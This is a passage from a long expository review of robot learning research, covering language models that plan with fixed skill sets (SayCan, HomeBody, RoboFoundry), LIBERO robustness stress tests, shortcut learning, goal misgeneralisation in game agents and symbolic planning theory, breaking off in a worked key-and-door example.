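The second version learns much faster than the first. But it did poorly on both robots with the least data, and even with the most data it failed almost half the time on the SO101. These results measure quick adaptation, so they can't be compared directly with OmniAct's, which used no data from the test robots.

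The larger Gemini Robotics 2 model controls a humanoid's whole body, and its results show that success also depends on the posture a task requires. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports the following figures from the company's charts for Apollo, a humanoid made by Apptronik, and Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* gives the same ones:

| Where the object was | Success |
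|---|---|
| On a shelf | 76.3% |
| On a table | 68.4% |
| On the floor | 45.7% |

The lower score is not surprising, because the robot has to bend or crouch without losing its balance to pick something up from the floor. The result resembles Adolph's finding that infants judged a gap well while sitting but badly while crawling. However, the reports don't give the amount of practice the robot had at each height, and an object on the floor may also be harder for it to see.

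With a different pair of hands, Apollo unscrewed a light bulb in 92 per cent of attempts but installed one in only 36 per cent. Both tasks involve the same object and nearly the same turning movement, but installing a bulb also requires the robot to line it up with the socket. The robot therefore probably has trouble moving precisely, not recognising the bulb.

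## Language models that control robots through a fixed set of skills

When a person coached π0.7 through loading an air fryer, the coach chose each step and the robot carried it out. A language model can take the coach's place. Its training text covers a very wide range of household jobs, while the robot may have only a few skills, such as grasping an object or opening a drawer. Because choosing steps and carrying them out are separate, researchers can investigate whether a task failed because the model chose the wrong step or because the robot couldn't perform the right one.

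### How SayCan weighs usefulness against feasibility

Google researchers released an early system of this kind, SayCan, in April 2022. Language models could already break a chore into steps. A model could infer that cleaning up a spill involves getting a rag and going to the spill, and that a placemat would make a poor rag, as Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* explains. But the model had no information about what the robot could reach, so it could propose a step that was sensible in general but impossible at that moment.

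*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022), the paper that introduced SayCan, describes how the system combines two estimates for each skill. The language model rates how useful the skill would be as the next step. A value function, the kind of learned estimate that Shah and colleagues used to describe an agent's situation, gives the chance that the skill would succeed from where the robot is now. SayCan multiplies the two and carries out the skill with the highest product:

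score = P(skill is useful | instruction, steps so far) × P(skill succeeds | present state).

Suppose someone asks the robot to clean up a spill, and the rag is on the other side of the room. With invented numbers, the scores might be:

| Skill | Usefulness | Chance of success now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe the spill | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.010 |
| Pick up the rag | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| Go to the rag | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.135 |
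| Pick up the placemat | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.048 |

If the robot used only the language model's scores, it would try to wipe the spill, which it can't do with an empty gripper. It would choose the placemat if it used only the value function. Multiplying the two scores sends it to the rag. Once it arrives, its chance of picking up the rag might rise from 0.05 to 0.85, and that skill would then have the highest score.

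Because the two numbers are multiplied, a number close to zero in either column effectively rules a skill out. But this depends on an accurate value function. If it gives a high chance of success to grasping a rag that is slightly out of reach, the robot will keep trying to grasp it. The robot can also only choose skills on the list, so without a wiping skill it will never clean up the spill.

The researchers also found that a better language model alone improved the robot's performance, so in 2022 the choice of steps was still limiting what the robot could do.

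### HomeBody in an unfamiliar kitchen

HomeBody, a 2026 project from Stanford's Movement Lab and Caltech, uses a far more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, to control a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot about 1.3 metres tall. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* describes two tasks in a kitchen that was new to the robot. In one, the robot had to gather bags of coffee on the kitchen island and throw away spoiled milk and juice cartons. In the other, a person asked it to fetch some forgotten medicine and throw away the spoiled carton.

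The system works in three phases, which Heute's *KI-Roboter räumt selbstständig die Küche auf* also describes:

1. The researchers tell Astra that it is a kitchen robot and should explore the room.
2. Astra chooses where to look while cameras and a laser scanner measure the room. From these measurements the system builds a simulated copy of the kitchen, which records where things are when the robot can no longer see them.
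3. A person sets a task, and Astra carries it out by calling skills.

The robot has five skills, including grasping and opening a drawer. Astra specifies what should happen and where, and a laptop calculates how the arm should move. The researchers used no training data from this kitchen, although the robot mapped it before starting work.

SayCan estimates whether a skill will succeed before trying it, whereas HomeBody relies more on trying a skill and recovering if it fails. If the hand closes on nothing, the robot tries a different grasp or stands somewhere else. If that doesn't help, the system reports the problem to Astra, which makes a new plan.

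Nobody had told the robot where the medicine was, so Astra searched the stored images and found the right drawer. The robot opened it with its right hand, handed over the tablets and disposed of the carton with its left. Finding the drawer required some idea of what medicine looks like, which the five skills do not provide.

The failures in the two press accounts are all of one type:

| Type of failure | Reported for HomeBody | What it could look like |
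|---|---|---|
| Wrong understanding | None | Throwing away fresh milk |
| Wrong choice of skill | None | Reaching for the tablets before opening the drawer |
| Failed movement | Missed grasps, failed attempts at the drawer, finger motors that overheat | A hand closing beside the carton |

This pattern suggests that the robot's hands limited it more than Astra's understanding did. The evidence is weak because neither newspaper gives the number of trials or a success rate, and the team has shown only two tasks in one laboratory kitchen. Videos of successful runs would also tend to leave out misunderstandings, because the robot can correct a missed grasp and still finish the task, but a misunderstanding would probably have ruined the run.

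The tasks may also have been a weak test of understanding. Berliner Zeitung describes the cartons as spoiled, and Heute describes them as empty. If every carton in the kitchen was rubbish, the robot didn't need to tell good milk from bad. Putting a fresh carton next to the old ones would make the test harder without requiring any new skill.

The robot is also slow. It stands still between movements while Astra, which runs on remote servers, computes the next step. Parts of the video run at up to 50 times normal speed, according to Heute.

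### What changed in RoboFoundry

HomeBody's results can't show how much depends on the way a model and its skills are connected. Liang, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *RoboFoundry* by keeping the model's parameters fixed and letting the model rewrite the system around it. The main result, according to 机器之心's *具身智能开始卷系统了* (2026), a Chinese press account, was that GPT-5.5's average success rate on EmbodiedBench, a set of 1,128 simulated tasks, rose from 56.9 to 72.7 per cent.

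The part that changed was a collection of files. Some hold instructions and memories, and determine what information the model receives. Others describe skills, including ways to combine them and recover from failures. The system revises these files as it works:

1. The model attempts a task, and the system records what happened.
2. If the attempt fails, the model attributes the failure to perception, reasoning, planning, or the saving, retrieval or use of stored information.
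3. It edits the relevant file and tries again. It keeps the edit if this solves the problem.
4. It turns the successful edit into a general rule and checks the rule against records of similar repairs in other tasks. The model itself judges whether the rule would have led to repairs at least as good as those that worked.

One task was to move every cleanser from a sink to a sofa. GPT-5.5 tried to pick up a cleanser, received a message that it was not near enough, and kept trying. The new rule was to trust such messages over how close things look, and to move before trying again. The robot could already walk and pick things up, so this edit changed only when it used those skills.

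Another edit came closer to teaching a skill because it changed the movement itself. The robot had to put a star into a shape sorter, but it let go above the opening. The revised instructions told it to keep hold of the star while lowering it into the hole. RoboFoundry builds longer procedures from basic skills, such as grasping and moving to a place, that were initially written by hand.

The press accounts are therefore right that the model stayed the same, but "the surrounding system" includes part of the robot's skill as well as its memory and instructions. The gains also differed between the four parts of EmbodiedBench:

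| Part of the benchmark | Actions available | GPT-5.5 alone | With RoboFoundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFRED | Whole steps, such as "pick up" | 76.7% | 84.0% |
| Habitat | Whole steps | 64.0% | 88.7% |
| Navigation | Small movements | 54.7% | 72.0% |
| Manipulation | Gripper positions and angles | 32.1% | 45.9% |

The largest gain was on Habitat, where the model calls ready-made steps instead of controlling an arm. Better use of the same actions eliminated more than two thirds of the failures. Scores were lowest, with or without RoboFoundry, on the tasks that required precise gripper movements.

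The 15.8-point rise probably overstates what RoboFoundry adds in ordinary use. In the main comparison, the model was limited to about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) at a time. With a limit of 16,000, GPT-5.5 alone scored 63.4 per cent and RoboFoundry added 8.3 points. The higher limit therefore accounted for about two fifths of the original gain, although it did not help every model.

RoboFoundry also learned from the tasks on which the researchers scored it, while the model alone started afresh each time. The system is designed to learn during use, and its early failures lowered its score. But when the researchers excluded 50 Habitat tasks from the learning, its score on them levelled off at 74 per cent, well below 88.7 per cent. Those tasks may have been harder than the rest, or some of the edits may have helped mainly with the tasks that prompted them.

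Liang and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to direct π0.5 in fitting nesting dolls together on a real robot. After early failures, the system added a check that the parts were aligned and a record of completed steps. It succeeded in 70 per cent of ten attempts, compared with 30 per cent for the same version of π0.5 alone. With so few attempts, the difference could be due to chance. The difference was larger with towels. The system developed a folding procedure on a blue towel, then folded green and pink towels of other materials over 80 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for π0.5 alone.

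### Whether skills now set the limit

In Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*, Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics lab Pantograph, argues that once a robot can reliably perform dexterous acts, the AI needed to chain them into complex tasks will already be available. Physical Intelligence, by contrast, argues that as individual skills improve, the bottleneck is increasingly how a robot uses them, because a job like cleaning a kitchen requires it to remember where things are and what it has already tried.

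Several tests support Gajewski. In November 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had nine language models control a simulated G1 by writing code. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that all nine earned full marks for navigating a warehouse, but none got any laundry into a washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they put a total of five dishes in the rack. When they moved a box onto a shelf, they pressed it between the robot's palms and never gripped it with the fingers.

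*LIVIN* (2026), a benchmark set in simulated copies of lived-in homes, shows a similar weakness. Using a G1 robot, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 61.9 per cent of attempts at moving jointed objects, but only 24.4 per cent of attempts at picking things up and placing them somewhere. Anthropic found that newer language models completed between 0 and 5.5 per cent of manipulation tasks when they had to control the movements at a low level, but did better when they could call existing policies for moving an arm.

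A robot that has a grasping skill can still miss an object by closing its hand in the wrong place. *HITCH* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem with a language model that controls a G1 through two tools. With the first, the model picks a point in the camera image and receives its position in three dimensions. The second carries out commands for walking, crouching, leaning and moving the hands. The researchers fine-tuned the model on five basic kinds of task, then tested it on new tasks from a benchmark called SIMPLE.

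| Model and tools | Success on SIMPLE |
|---|---|
| Trained on the basic tasks, without the measuring tool | 2.8% |
| Trained on the basic tasks, with the measuring tool | 51% |
| The same, plus five examples of each new task | 95% |

The first two rows differ in what the model could find out about distances, but not in how well the robot could move. Without the tool, the model presumably still recognised a box or a basket but couldn't tell where to put the hands. Yi and colleagues' model also failed every attempt to control an arm when they removed its distance measurement.

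The basic tasks also taught the model where a humanoid has to stand and how low it has to crouch before its hands can reach anything, which text and images rarely show. Lu and colleagues point out that a model may have a good understanding of space but little knowledge of how far such a body can reach. The mastery view counts this practical knowledge as part of a concept, and Adolph's infants had to learn it again in each posture.

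The researchers made the programs that produced the model's training examples search for objects and measure them, although the simulator could have supplied every position. Otherwise, an example might have shown the robot turning straight towards a basket it had not yet seen, which the model could have copied only by memorising where baskets stood in the training rooms. On a real G1, without any real-world training data, the model completed 13 of 20 carrying tasks and 6 of 10 navigation tasks.

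In a simulated test that changed the objects' positions or the task, RoboFoundry succeeded 91.9 per cent of the time on average. When Liang and colleagues gave it the exact position of every object, the average rose to 98.7 per cent, so most of its failures in the first case seem to have come from errors in locating objects.

Astra also has trouble tracking the results of its actions. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested it on 12 benchmarks and eight real robot set-ups. It often couldn't tell whether an action had succeeded or why one had failed. In household tasks, it focused on the current step and could leave a refrigerator open. It could correct some of its mistakes, since its success rate on one benchmark roughly tripled when it was allowed ten times as many steps. On real robots, safety and wear limit the number of attempts.

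Gajewski's claim is therefore about half right. The models in these tests usually seem to have learned what a dishwasher is for, and better hands and grasping skills would help them a great deal. But a robot with reliable skills would still need information about where objects are, what its body can reach and whether the last step worked. Some failures that look like clumsiness happen because this information is missing, and they don't clearly fit any of the categories used to sort HomeBody's failures, which are understanding, choice and movement.

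### Models that write new skills

Understanding Robots reports that Astra, unlike earlier general-purpose models, can do some tasks without a fixed list of skills by specifying each gripper position itself. In a simulated test by Nvidia, described in unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026), Astra succeeded 66.3 per cent of the time when it controlled the robot directly and 74.8 per cent in a continuous session of OpenAI's coding tool Codex. The best specialised robot model on the leaderboard had scored 51.0 per cent.

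The extra 8.5 points were expensive, as each success cost about $36.40 with Codex and $1.96 with direct control. Even direct control took an average of 18.56 seconds per decision, while specialised models took milliseconds. Direct control is also unreliable when a task needs precision. Berliner Zeitung cites tests by RoboCurve, a non-profit, in which Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but completed a harder task in only 2 of 20.

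A model can save time by writing a routine once and reusing it. *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra* (2026) describes how the model, without being asked, wrote a program that used camera feedback to correct the robot's movements. The researchers then turned the program into reusable skills and tested those separately. RoboCurve greatly improved Astra's results without changing the model, by adding control tools developed with Codex that let Astra adjust the robot's speed and send several commands at once. According to Laurente-Ticong, the robot arms stood three bottles upright in all ten attempts, up from five, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to four.

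*MOTIO* (2026) builds humanoid skills from ordinary videos of people, without demonstrations on the robot. An AI agent plans the contacts between body and object, tries them in a physics simulator and revises them. Across 33 skills, the median time per skill was 97 minutes of agent work and 2.8 hours from request to approval. A person had to approve each skill, so the process does not rely on the agent to recognise its own success.

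New skills also tend to suit the tasks that produced them. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, Astra studied demonstrations and wrote notes and small programs for later use. This raised its success rate on four humanoid tasks from 70.8 to 90.8 per cent, but the benefit shrank as the test tasks became less like the demonstrations. HomeBody could provide a cleaner test of whether a model can extend its own range of skills. Researchers would remove the drawer-opening skill, keep grasping and walking, and put the medicine in a drawer as before. Astra would have to work out that the robot can open the drawer by grasping the handle and stepping backwards. The same routine should work on a cupboard door only if it also allows for the hinge.

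## Robot models that fail when the scene or the instruction changes

When a language model directs a robot, a vision-language-action model (VLA) such as π0.5 often controls the movements. Developers usually test VLAs on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. The standard version has four suites of ten tasks. In a typical task, the arm has to put a can of alphabet soup in a basket. Many models succeed more than 95 per cent of the time.

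Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LIBERO-PRO* that these scores are inflated because the test tasks are the same as the training tasks. The instruction, objects, background and condition for success are identical. Only the objects' starting positions differ, and by too little for a person to notice.

A policy can therefore do well by memorising where to go. If the soup is in almost the same place in every demonstration, a policy could get a nearly perfect score by moving there, closing the gripper and carrying whatever it holds to the basket, using its cameras only for small corrections. It would pick up anything placed there, even though it would seem to have learned what alphabet soup is.

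### Moving the objects, the camera and the arm

Two teams published stress tests based on LIBERO in October 2025:

| What changes | LIBERO-Plus | LIBERO-PRO |
|---|---|---|
| Position of objects | Moves or turns the target, or adds distracting objects | Moves objects or swaps their places |
| Appearance of objects | – | Changes colour, texture or size |
| Camera | Changes its distance, angle or direction | – |
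| Arm | Changes its starting posture | – |
| Surroundings | Changes lighting and background | Changes lighting and background |
| Image quality | Adds noise or blur | – |
| Wording | Rewrites the instruction | Rewrites the instruction |
| Task | Names a different object, in a separate experiment | Asks for a different object or action |

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models. These are the success rates, in per cent, for five of them:

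| Model | Original | Camera | Arm | Wording | Lighting | Background | Noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |

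UniVLA and π0 score almost the same before the test conditions are changed, but UniVLA does much better when the arm starts in a new posture, and π0 does much better when the images are noisy. Across all ten models, moving the camera lowered scores by an average of 62 percentage points, changing the arm's starting posture lowered them by 60, and changing the background lowered them by 23.

Moving the camera hurts performance because reaching an object at a given point in the image now requires a different movement. A second camera on the wrist helps. OpenVLA-OFT has one, and a version without it succeeded only 16.8 per cent of the time after the outside camera moved. The wrist camera moves with the gripper, so an object in the middle of its image is always straight ahead of the gripper. Hill's simulated agent also generalised better with a view centred on itself. Changing the frame of reference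 for a policy's movements can have a similar effect. The policy in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) uses a local frame that depends on what it observes, and its gains were largest when the camera or the arm's starting posture changed.

Several models ignored extra objects on the table but failed when the target had moved. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded once the object was more than 0.2 units from its usual place, and π0.5 succeeded only up to about 0.4 units. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing, the arm still reached for the place where the bottle usually stood. When they put alphabet soup there instead, the arm picked up the soup.

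### Changing or removing the instruction

Rewording the instruction lowered the ten models' scores by 25 points on average, less than any other change except a new background. The models may have interpreted the new wording correctly, or their actions may have depended little on the instruction in the first place. Fei and colleagues tested the second possibility by leaving the instruction blank. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the suite of object tasks, but much worse on long tasks. Zhou and colleagues replaced the instruction with strings of random letters, and the arm still put the salad dressing in the basket.

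A policy might rely on the scene only when it has no usable instruction, so a stricter test is to give it a valid instruction for a different task. Fei and colleagues changed "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce" when both were on the table. Success fell almost to zero, and the arm usually carried out the original task. If the scene is enough to identify the task during training, training does little to make the policy learn what the instruction means.

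However, these policies do use camera images to guide their movements. When Fei and colleagues blacked out every camera image, success fell nearly to zero. When they blacked out only the outside camera, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded between 43 and 67 per cent of the time. The policies probably recognise a familiar scene, start a familiar movement and use the wrist camera to adjust it.

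Memorised movements are also hard to combine. Zhou and colleagues found that a model could put a bowl on a stove and could turn the stove on, but consistently failed when given a single instruction to do both.

### When the camera angle predicts the task

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* that pooling data from many laboratories can also cause this problem, even though such data covers more scenes than LIBERO. They tested three policies trained on the Open X-Embodiment collection, which has over a million recordings. When asked in simulation to put a spoon on a towel, all three went for a Coke can instead. The spoon task came from one laboratory's dataset and the Coke task from another's, and the policies presumably responded to the scene as if it came from the Coke dataset.

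Each laboratory tends to have its own room, camera angle and short list of tasks. Suppose laboratory A films from the left and only demonstrates putting a block in a bowl, while laboratory B films from the right and only demonstrates putting it in a mug. In their pooled data, the camera angle predicts the movement as well as the instruction does. A policy that relies on the angle makes no errors on the training data, but it will move toward the bowl if someone films it from the left and asks for the mug.

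Xing and colleagues measure the strength of such a link with normalised mutual information:

*Ī*(*u*, *v*) = 2*I*(*u*, *v*) / [*H*(*u*) + *H*(*v*)].

Here *u* is the task and *v* is the camera angle. *H* measures the uncertainty about each one alone, and *I* measures how much knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. The result is 1 if each fully determines the other and 0 if they are unrelated. Applied to the two laboratories, with every listed combination equally common, the formula gives:

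| Training data | Link between angle and task |
|---|---|
| Bowl from the left, mug from the right | 1 |
| The same, with ten times as many demonstrations | 1 |
| The original data, plus a third laboratory that films a drawer task from behind | 1 |
| The original data, plus a drawer task filmed from both the left and the right | 0.4 |
| The original data, plus the bowl from the right and the mug from the left | 0 |

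Adding more data of the same kind or a third laboratory does not weaken the link, although the third laboratory makes the collection more varied. Xing and colleagues also found this in simulation, where success on new pairings of task and angle fell to zero when they increased the number of camera angles from two to ten but gave each task its own angle.

Filming the missing pairings removes the link completely, but the drawer task can help even though it includes neither pairing. With that task in the data, a view from the left could mean either the bowl or the drawer, so the policy has to use the instruction to choose. Xing and colleagues tested this on a real arm by fine-tuning π0 on two datasets, each with its own camera angle and object, and then swapping the angles. The policy succeeded in 20 per cent of attempts. Adding a third object filmed from both angles raised this to 75 per cent,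 and they saw no further sign of the shortcut. Generating artificial images of each scene from the other angle raised success from 20 to 55 per cent.

π0 had already trained on a large amount of robot data before this experiment, so broad pretraining did not protect it from learning a shortcut during fine-tuning. The real-robot test was small, though, and people judged how far each policy was relying on the shortcut.

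### Agents that kept their skills but pursued the wrong goal

Researchers had earlier found a similar failure in game-playing agents. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

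The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. Their definition compares two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. One is that it is pursuing some reward, and the other is that it follows a policy with no particular goal. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little of the intended reward but

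*p*_agent(τ) > *p*_device(τ),

which means that the first explanation makes its path more probable.

The agents' skill generalised but their goal did not, because training had varied the obstacles and not the position of the coin. An agent that memorised a sequence of jumps would have failed on the next level, so it had to learn to deal with obstacles in general. Running to the right, however, always led to the coin, so nothing in training showed that the coin was the goal, and moving right was probably easier to learn.

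Putting the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that spreading coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Agents needed more variation in a maze, where Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in the top right corner. The mouse kept heading for the corner until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent learned to go for the coin by continuing to train on levels where the coin had been moved, although it received no rewards on those levels.

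In another game, agents earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest required a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them was useful. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agents often collected all of them before opening the remaining chests. They had learned to treat collecting keys as a goal in itself, although only opening chests earned a reward.

The robot failures can be divided in the same way. An arm that misses the soup after someone moves the camera has lost some of its capability, while one that puts the soup in the basket when asked for tomato sauce has kept its skill but carried out the wrong task. The second kind of failure may be more dangerous, as Langosco and colleagues argue, because a capable agent can do a lot in pursuit of the wrong goal.

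### How newer models perform

Newer models handle visual changes better. The best standard model in Fei and colleagues' overall comparison scored 69.6 per cent on LIBERO-Plus. In 2026, *Libra-VLA* reported 79.5 per cent without training on the altered scenes, and *Beyond Data Scaling* reported 82.6 per cent for VLAct. *RoboSeed* (2026) breaks down the results for another model, ABot-M0, which scored 96.8 per cent on LIBERO and 80.0 per cent on LIBERO-Plus. ABot-M0 succeeded about 94 per cent of the time with new lighting or backgrounds, but only 66 per cent with a new camera position and 61 per cent with a new arm posture.

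These scores say little about whether a model follows instructions, because LIBERO-Plus rewords the instruction without changing the task. LIBERO-PRO does change it, and the results for two models trained on LIBERO are very different:

| Model | Different task in the same scene | Objects' positions swapped | Average over four kinds of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 0.75% | 20.8% | 53.3% |
| Reasoning model | 57.4% | 57.5% | 62.1% |

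The second model comes from *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026), which also averages Zhou and colleagues' results for π0.5. The averages differ by only nine points because π0.5 did much better on the other two kinds of change, scoring about 96 per cent on each. Judging by its figures, the reasoning model succeeded about 74 per cent of the time on the unaltered tasks. A developer who looked only at the ordinary LIBERO score would choose π0.5, which almost never did a different task when asked.

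Having another system direct a policy can improve its performance without retraining. In *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026), a system with extra tools and a way of recovering from errors directed π0.5 and raised its average success on six LIBERO-PRO suites from 12.8 to 53.3 per cent. There is also some encouraging evidence from real robots, where π0.7 could often put rubbish in the tub and dishes in the bin even though its training data showed the reverse.

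*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models with 22 kinds of change, including delayed commands and faulty joint readings. Their success rates fell from 79–97 per cent to 40–63 per cent. Adding one irrelevant clause to the instruction reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success rate almost to zero, although Fei and colleagues had found that it could do object tasks with no instruction. The instruction evidently affects this model, even if the model makes little use of its meaning.

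### What π0.5 represents when an object moves

A robot that reaches for the wrong place may have failed to recognise the object, or may have recognised it without using that information. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*. They first showed six models a familiar scene but asked for a different object, which was not in its usual training position. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA went to where the scene's original target stood. π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 went to where the requested object had stood in training.

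So the π models do use the instruction, but mostly to recall a location. In an ordinary success test, this failure looks the same as ignoring the instruction, because both score near zero.

Zhang and colleagues then examined attention, the mechanism a VLA uses to combine information from patches of an image and words of an instruction. When they moved a wine bottle, the share of π0.5's attention from the bottle's name to its new position rose from 0 to 30 per cent. The vision-language model from which all three π models were built showed a similar shift, but π0 and π0-FAST did not. They had already lost this ability before they trained on LIBERO. Training on web material may have preserved it in π0.5, but the comparison does not isolate the cause.

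Attention to the right object does not prove that the policy uses what it finds there. The researchers therefore blocked two routes by which the instruction can affect the movement:

1. On the grounding route, image patches take in information from the instruction, and the part of the model that produces movements then reads the patches.
2. On the direct route, the part that produces movements reads the instruction itself.

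| π0.5 | Reached the moved object, out of 200 attempts |
|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 29 |
| Grounding route blocked | 0 |
| Direct route blocked | 64 |

π0.5 does use its knowledge of where the object is, since it never reached a moved object without the grounding route. But the direct route often pulls the arm back to the old place. When the objects were in their usual places, π0.5 reached the target in 199 of 200 attempts with the direct route blocked, so an ordinary test would give no hint of the conflict.

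The researchers used this finding to correct the policy while it was running. Like π0.7, π0.5 refines random numbers into movements. If *v* is its normal prediction for the next refinement, the corrected version is

*v*′ = *v* + *a*(*v* − *v*₁) − *b*(*v* − *v*₂).

*v*₁ is the prediction when image patches from the main camera receive no information from the names of objects, and *v*₂ is the prediction when the direct route is blocked. The first difference is therefore the effect of grounding, which *a* strengthens. The second difference is the effect of the direct route, which the researchers removed by setting *b* to 1. With swapped objects, success rose from 16.6 to 40.8 per cent without retraining.

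*When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) uses a simpler correction that strengthens the instruction's whole effect, much as SIMA's guidance did. This should help a policy that ignores its instruction. But Zhang and colleagues point out that in π0.5 it would strengthen the memory of the old location as well as the search for the object.

*Beyond Data Scaling* found another way robot training can narrow what a model has learned. After a vision-language model was trained to control robots through one kind of output network, it did well when that network was replaced with another of the same kind but poorly with other kinds, so its internal representations had become specialised to the kind used in training. Freezing the model's vision system and half of its language layers during robot pretraining raised success on LIBERO-Plus by 3.7 per cent.

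### Whether the stress tests are fair

Some altered tasks are impossible for any policy to do reliably. One of Chen and colleagues' changes removes details from the instruction but leaves the goal the same. If "the black bowl next to the cookie box" becomes "the bowl" and there are two bowls, even a person would have to guess. It is also unclear what a robot should do when its instruction is "xxx". Continuing with the only task it has ever done in that scene would be a poor choice in a home, but in LIBERO the robot can't ask what the user meant.

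The size of a change matters too. LIBERO-Plus can swing the camera round by up to 75 degrees, which is a lot for a policy trained with a fixed camera. In Chen and colleagues' tests, even the mildest motion blur cut one model's success by about a third, and the strongest cut it hardly any further, so part of the loss may have come from something other than the blur. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), people checked every altered task six times to make sure it was valid, and there were still large drops among 17 policies.

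A more basic objection is that the training data didn't specify what the policy should do in the new situation. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It usually chose the gem, but nothing in its training made that wrong. Similarly, if the soup is always in one place during training, "go to the soup" and "go to that place" fit the demonstrations equally well. This is a good reason not to blame the model's design, but the robot still can't find the soup when a user moves it.

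More varied training data can resolve some of these ambiguities. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional demonstrations with altered scenes. Its success rate with new camera positions rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent, so narrow data caused much of the original failure. With new arm postures, the success rate rose only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent. The extra data contained the same kinds of change as the test, so these gains don't show that the model would cope with other kinds.

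The original benchmark, LIBERO, also has faults. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) checked five benchmarks for problems such as tasks that a policy can solve by shortcuts and differences too small to be statistically significant. LIBERO failed several of these checks. RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0 failed fewer, although researchers cite them less often as evidence of progress.

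The stress tests may be too easy, because most of them change one thing at a time, while a robot in an unfamiliar home would usually face several changes at once. If a policy keeps 80 per cent of its normal success rate under new lighting and 70 per cent under image noise, it should keep 56 per cent under both, provided the two effects are independent. When Fei and colleagues combined changes in pairs, OpenVLA-OFT did worse than it would have if the effects were independent.

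## What theorems say about skills, goals and internal representations

A robot can do well on familiar tasks by using shortcuts, so some theorists have looked for kinds of success that no shortcut could explain. They assume that an agent has certain skills, can cope with changed surroundings, or can achieve a certain range of goals, and then prove what it must have learned.

### Preconditions and effects

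*From Skills to Symbols* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2018) considers an agent that has to plan with skills it already has. Each skill has a precondition set, which contains all the states in which the agent can start the skill, and an effect set, which contains all the states the skill might produce. A symbol names a set of states and comes with a test for whether the current state is in that set. For example, "door open" names the set of states in which a room's door is open, whatever else is in the room.

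Suppose the agent could be in any state in a set *Z*, and its plan is to use skill 1 and then skill 2. It can check whether the plan is certain to work as follows:

1. It checks that every state in *Z* is in the precondition set of skill 1.
2. It works out *Z*₁, the set of states that skill 1 could produce from *Z*.
3. It checks that every state in *Z*₁ is in the precondition set of skill 2.

If *I*₁ and *I*₂ are the two precondition sets, the plan is certain to work exactly when

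*Z* ⊆ *I*₁ and *Z*₁ ⊆ *I*₂.

Longer plans repeat the same check, so symbols for the precondition sets and for the states each skill can lead to are sufficient for judging any plan. They are also necessary for always judging correctly, because an agent that treats two states alike when it can start a skill in only one of them will be wrong about some plan that uses the skill. But an agent that never judges plans doesn't need the symbols, and the theorem leaves open how a network might store them.

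*Z*₁ can be hard to work out when a skill's result depends on where the agent starts. Walking through the door in front of it can lead the agent to many different rooms, so Konidaris and colleagues would split this into a separate skill for each door. Many skills end in much the same way wherever they start, and for these the agent can use the effect set in place of *Z*₁. Other skills change only part of the world. Picking up a key doesn't change the door, for example, so the agent combines the skill's effect with what was already true of everything else.

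### A key, a door and a fourth skill

Imagine a robot within reach of a closed, locked door and a key on a hook. It has three skills:

| Skill | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up the key | The key is on the hook | The robot is holding the key |
| Unlock the door | The robot is holding the key and the door is locked | The door is unlocked |
| Push the door | The door is unlocked and closed | The door is open |

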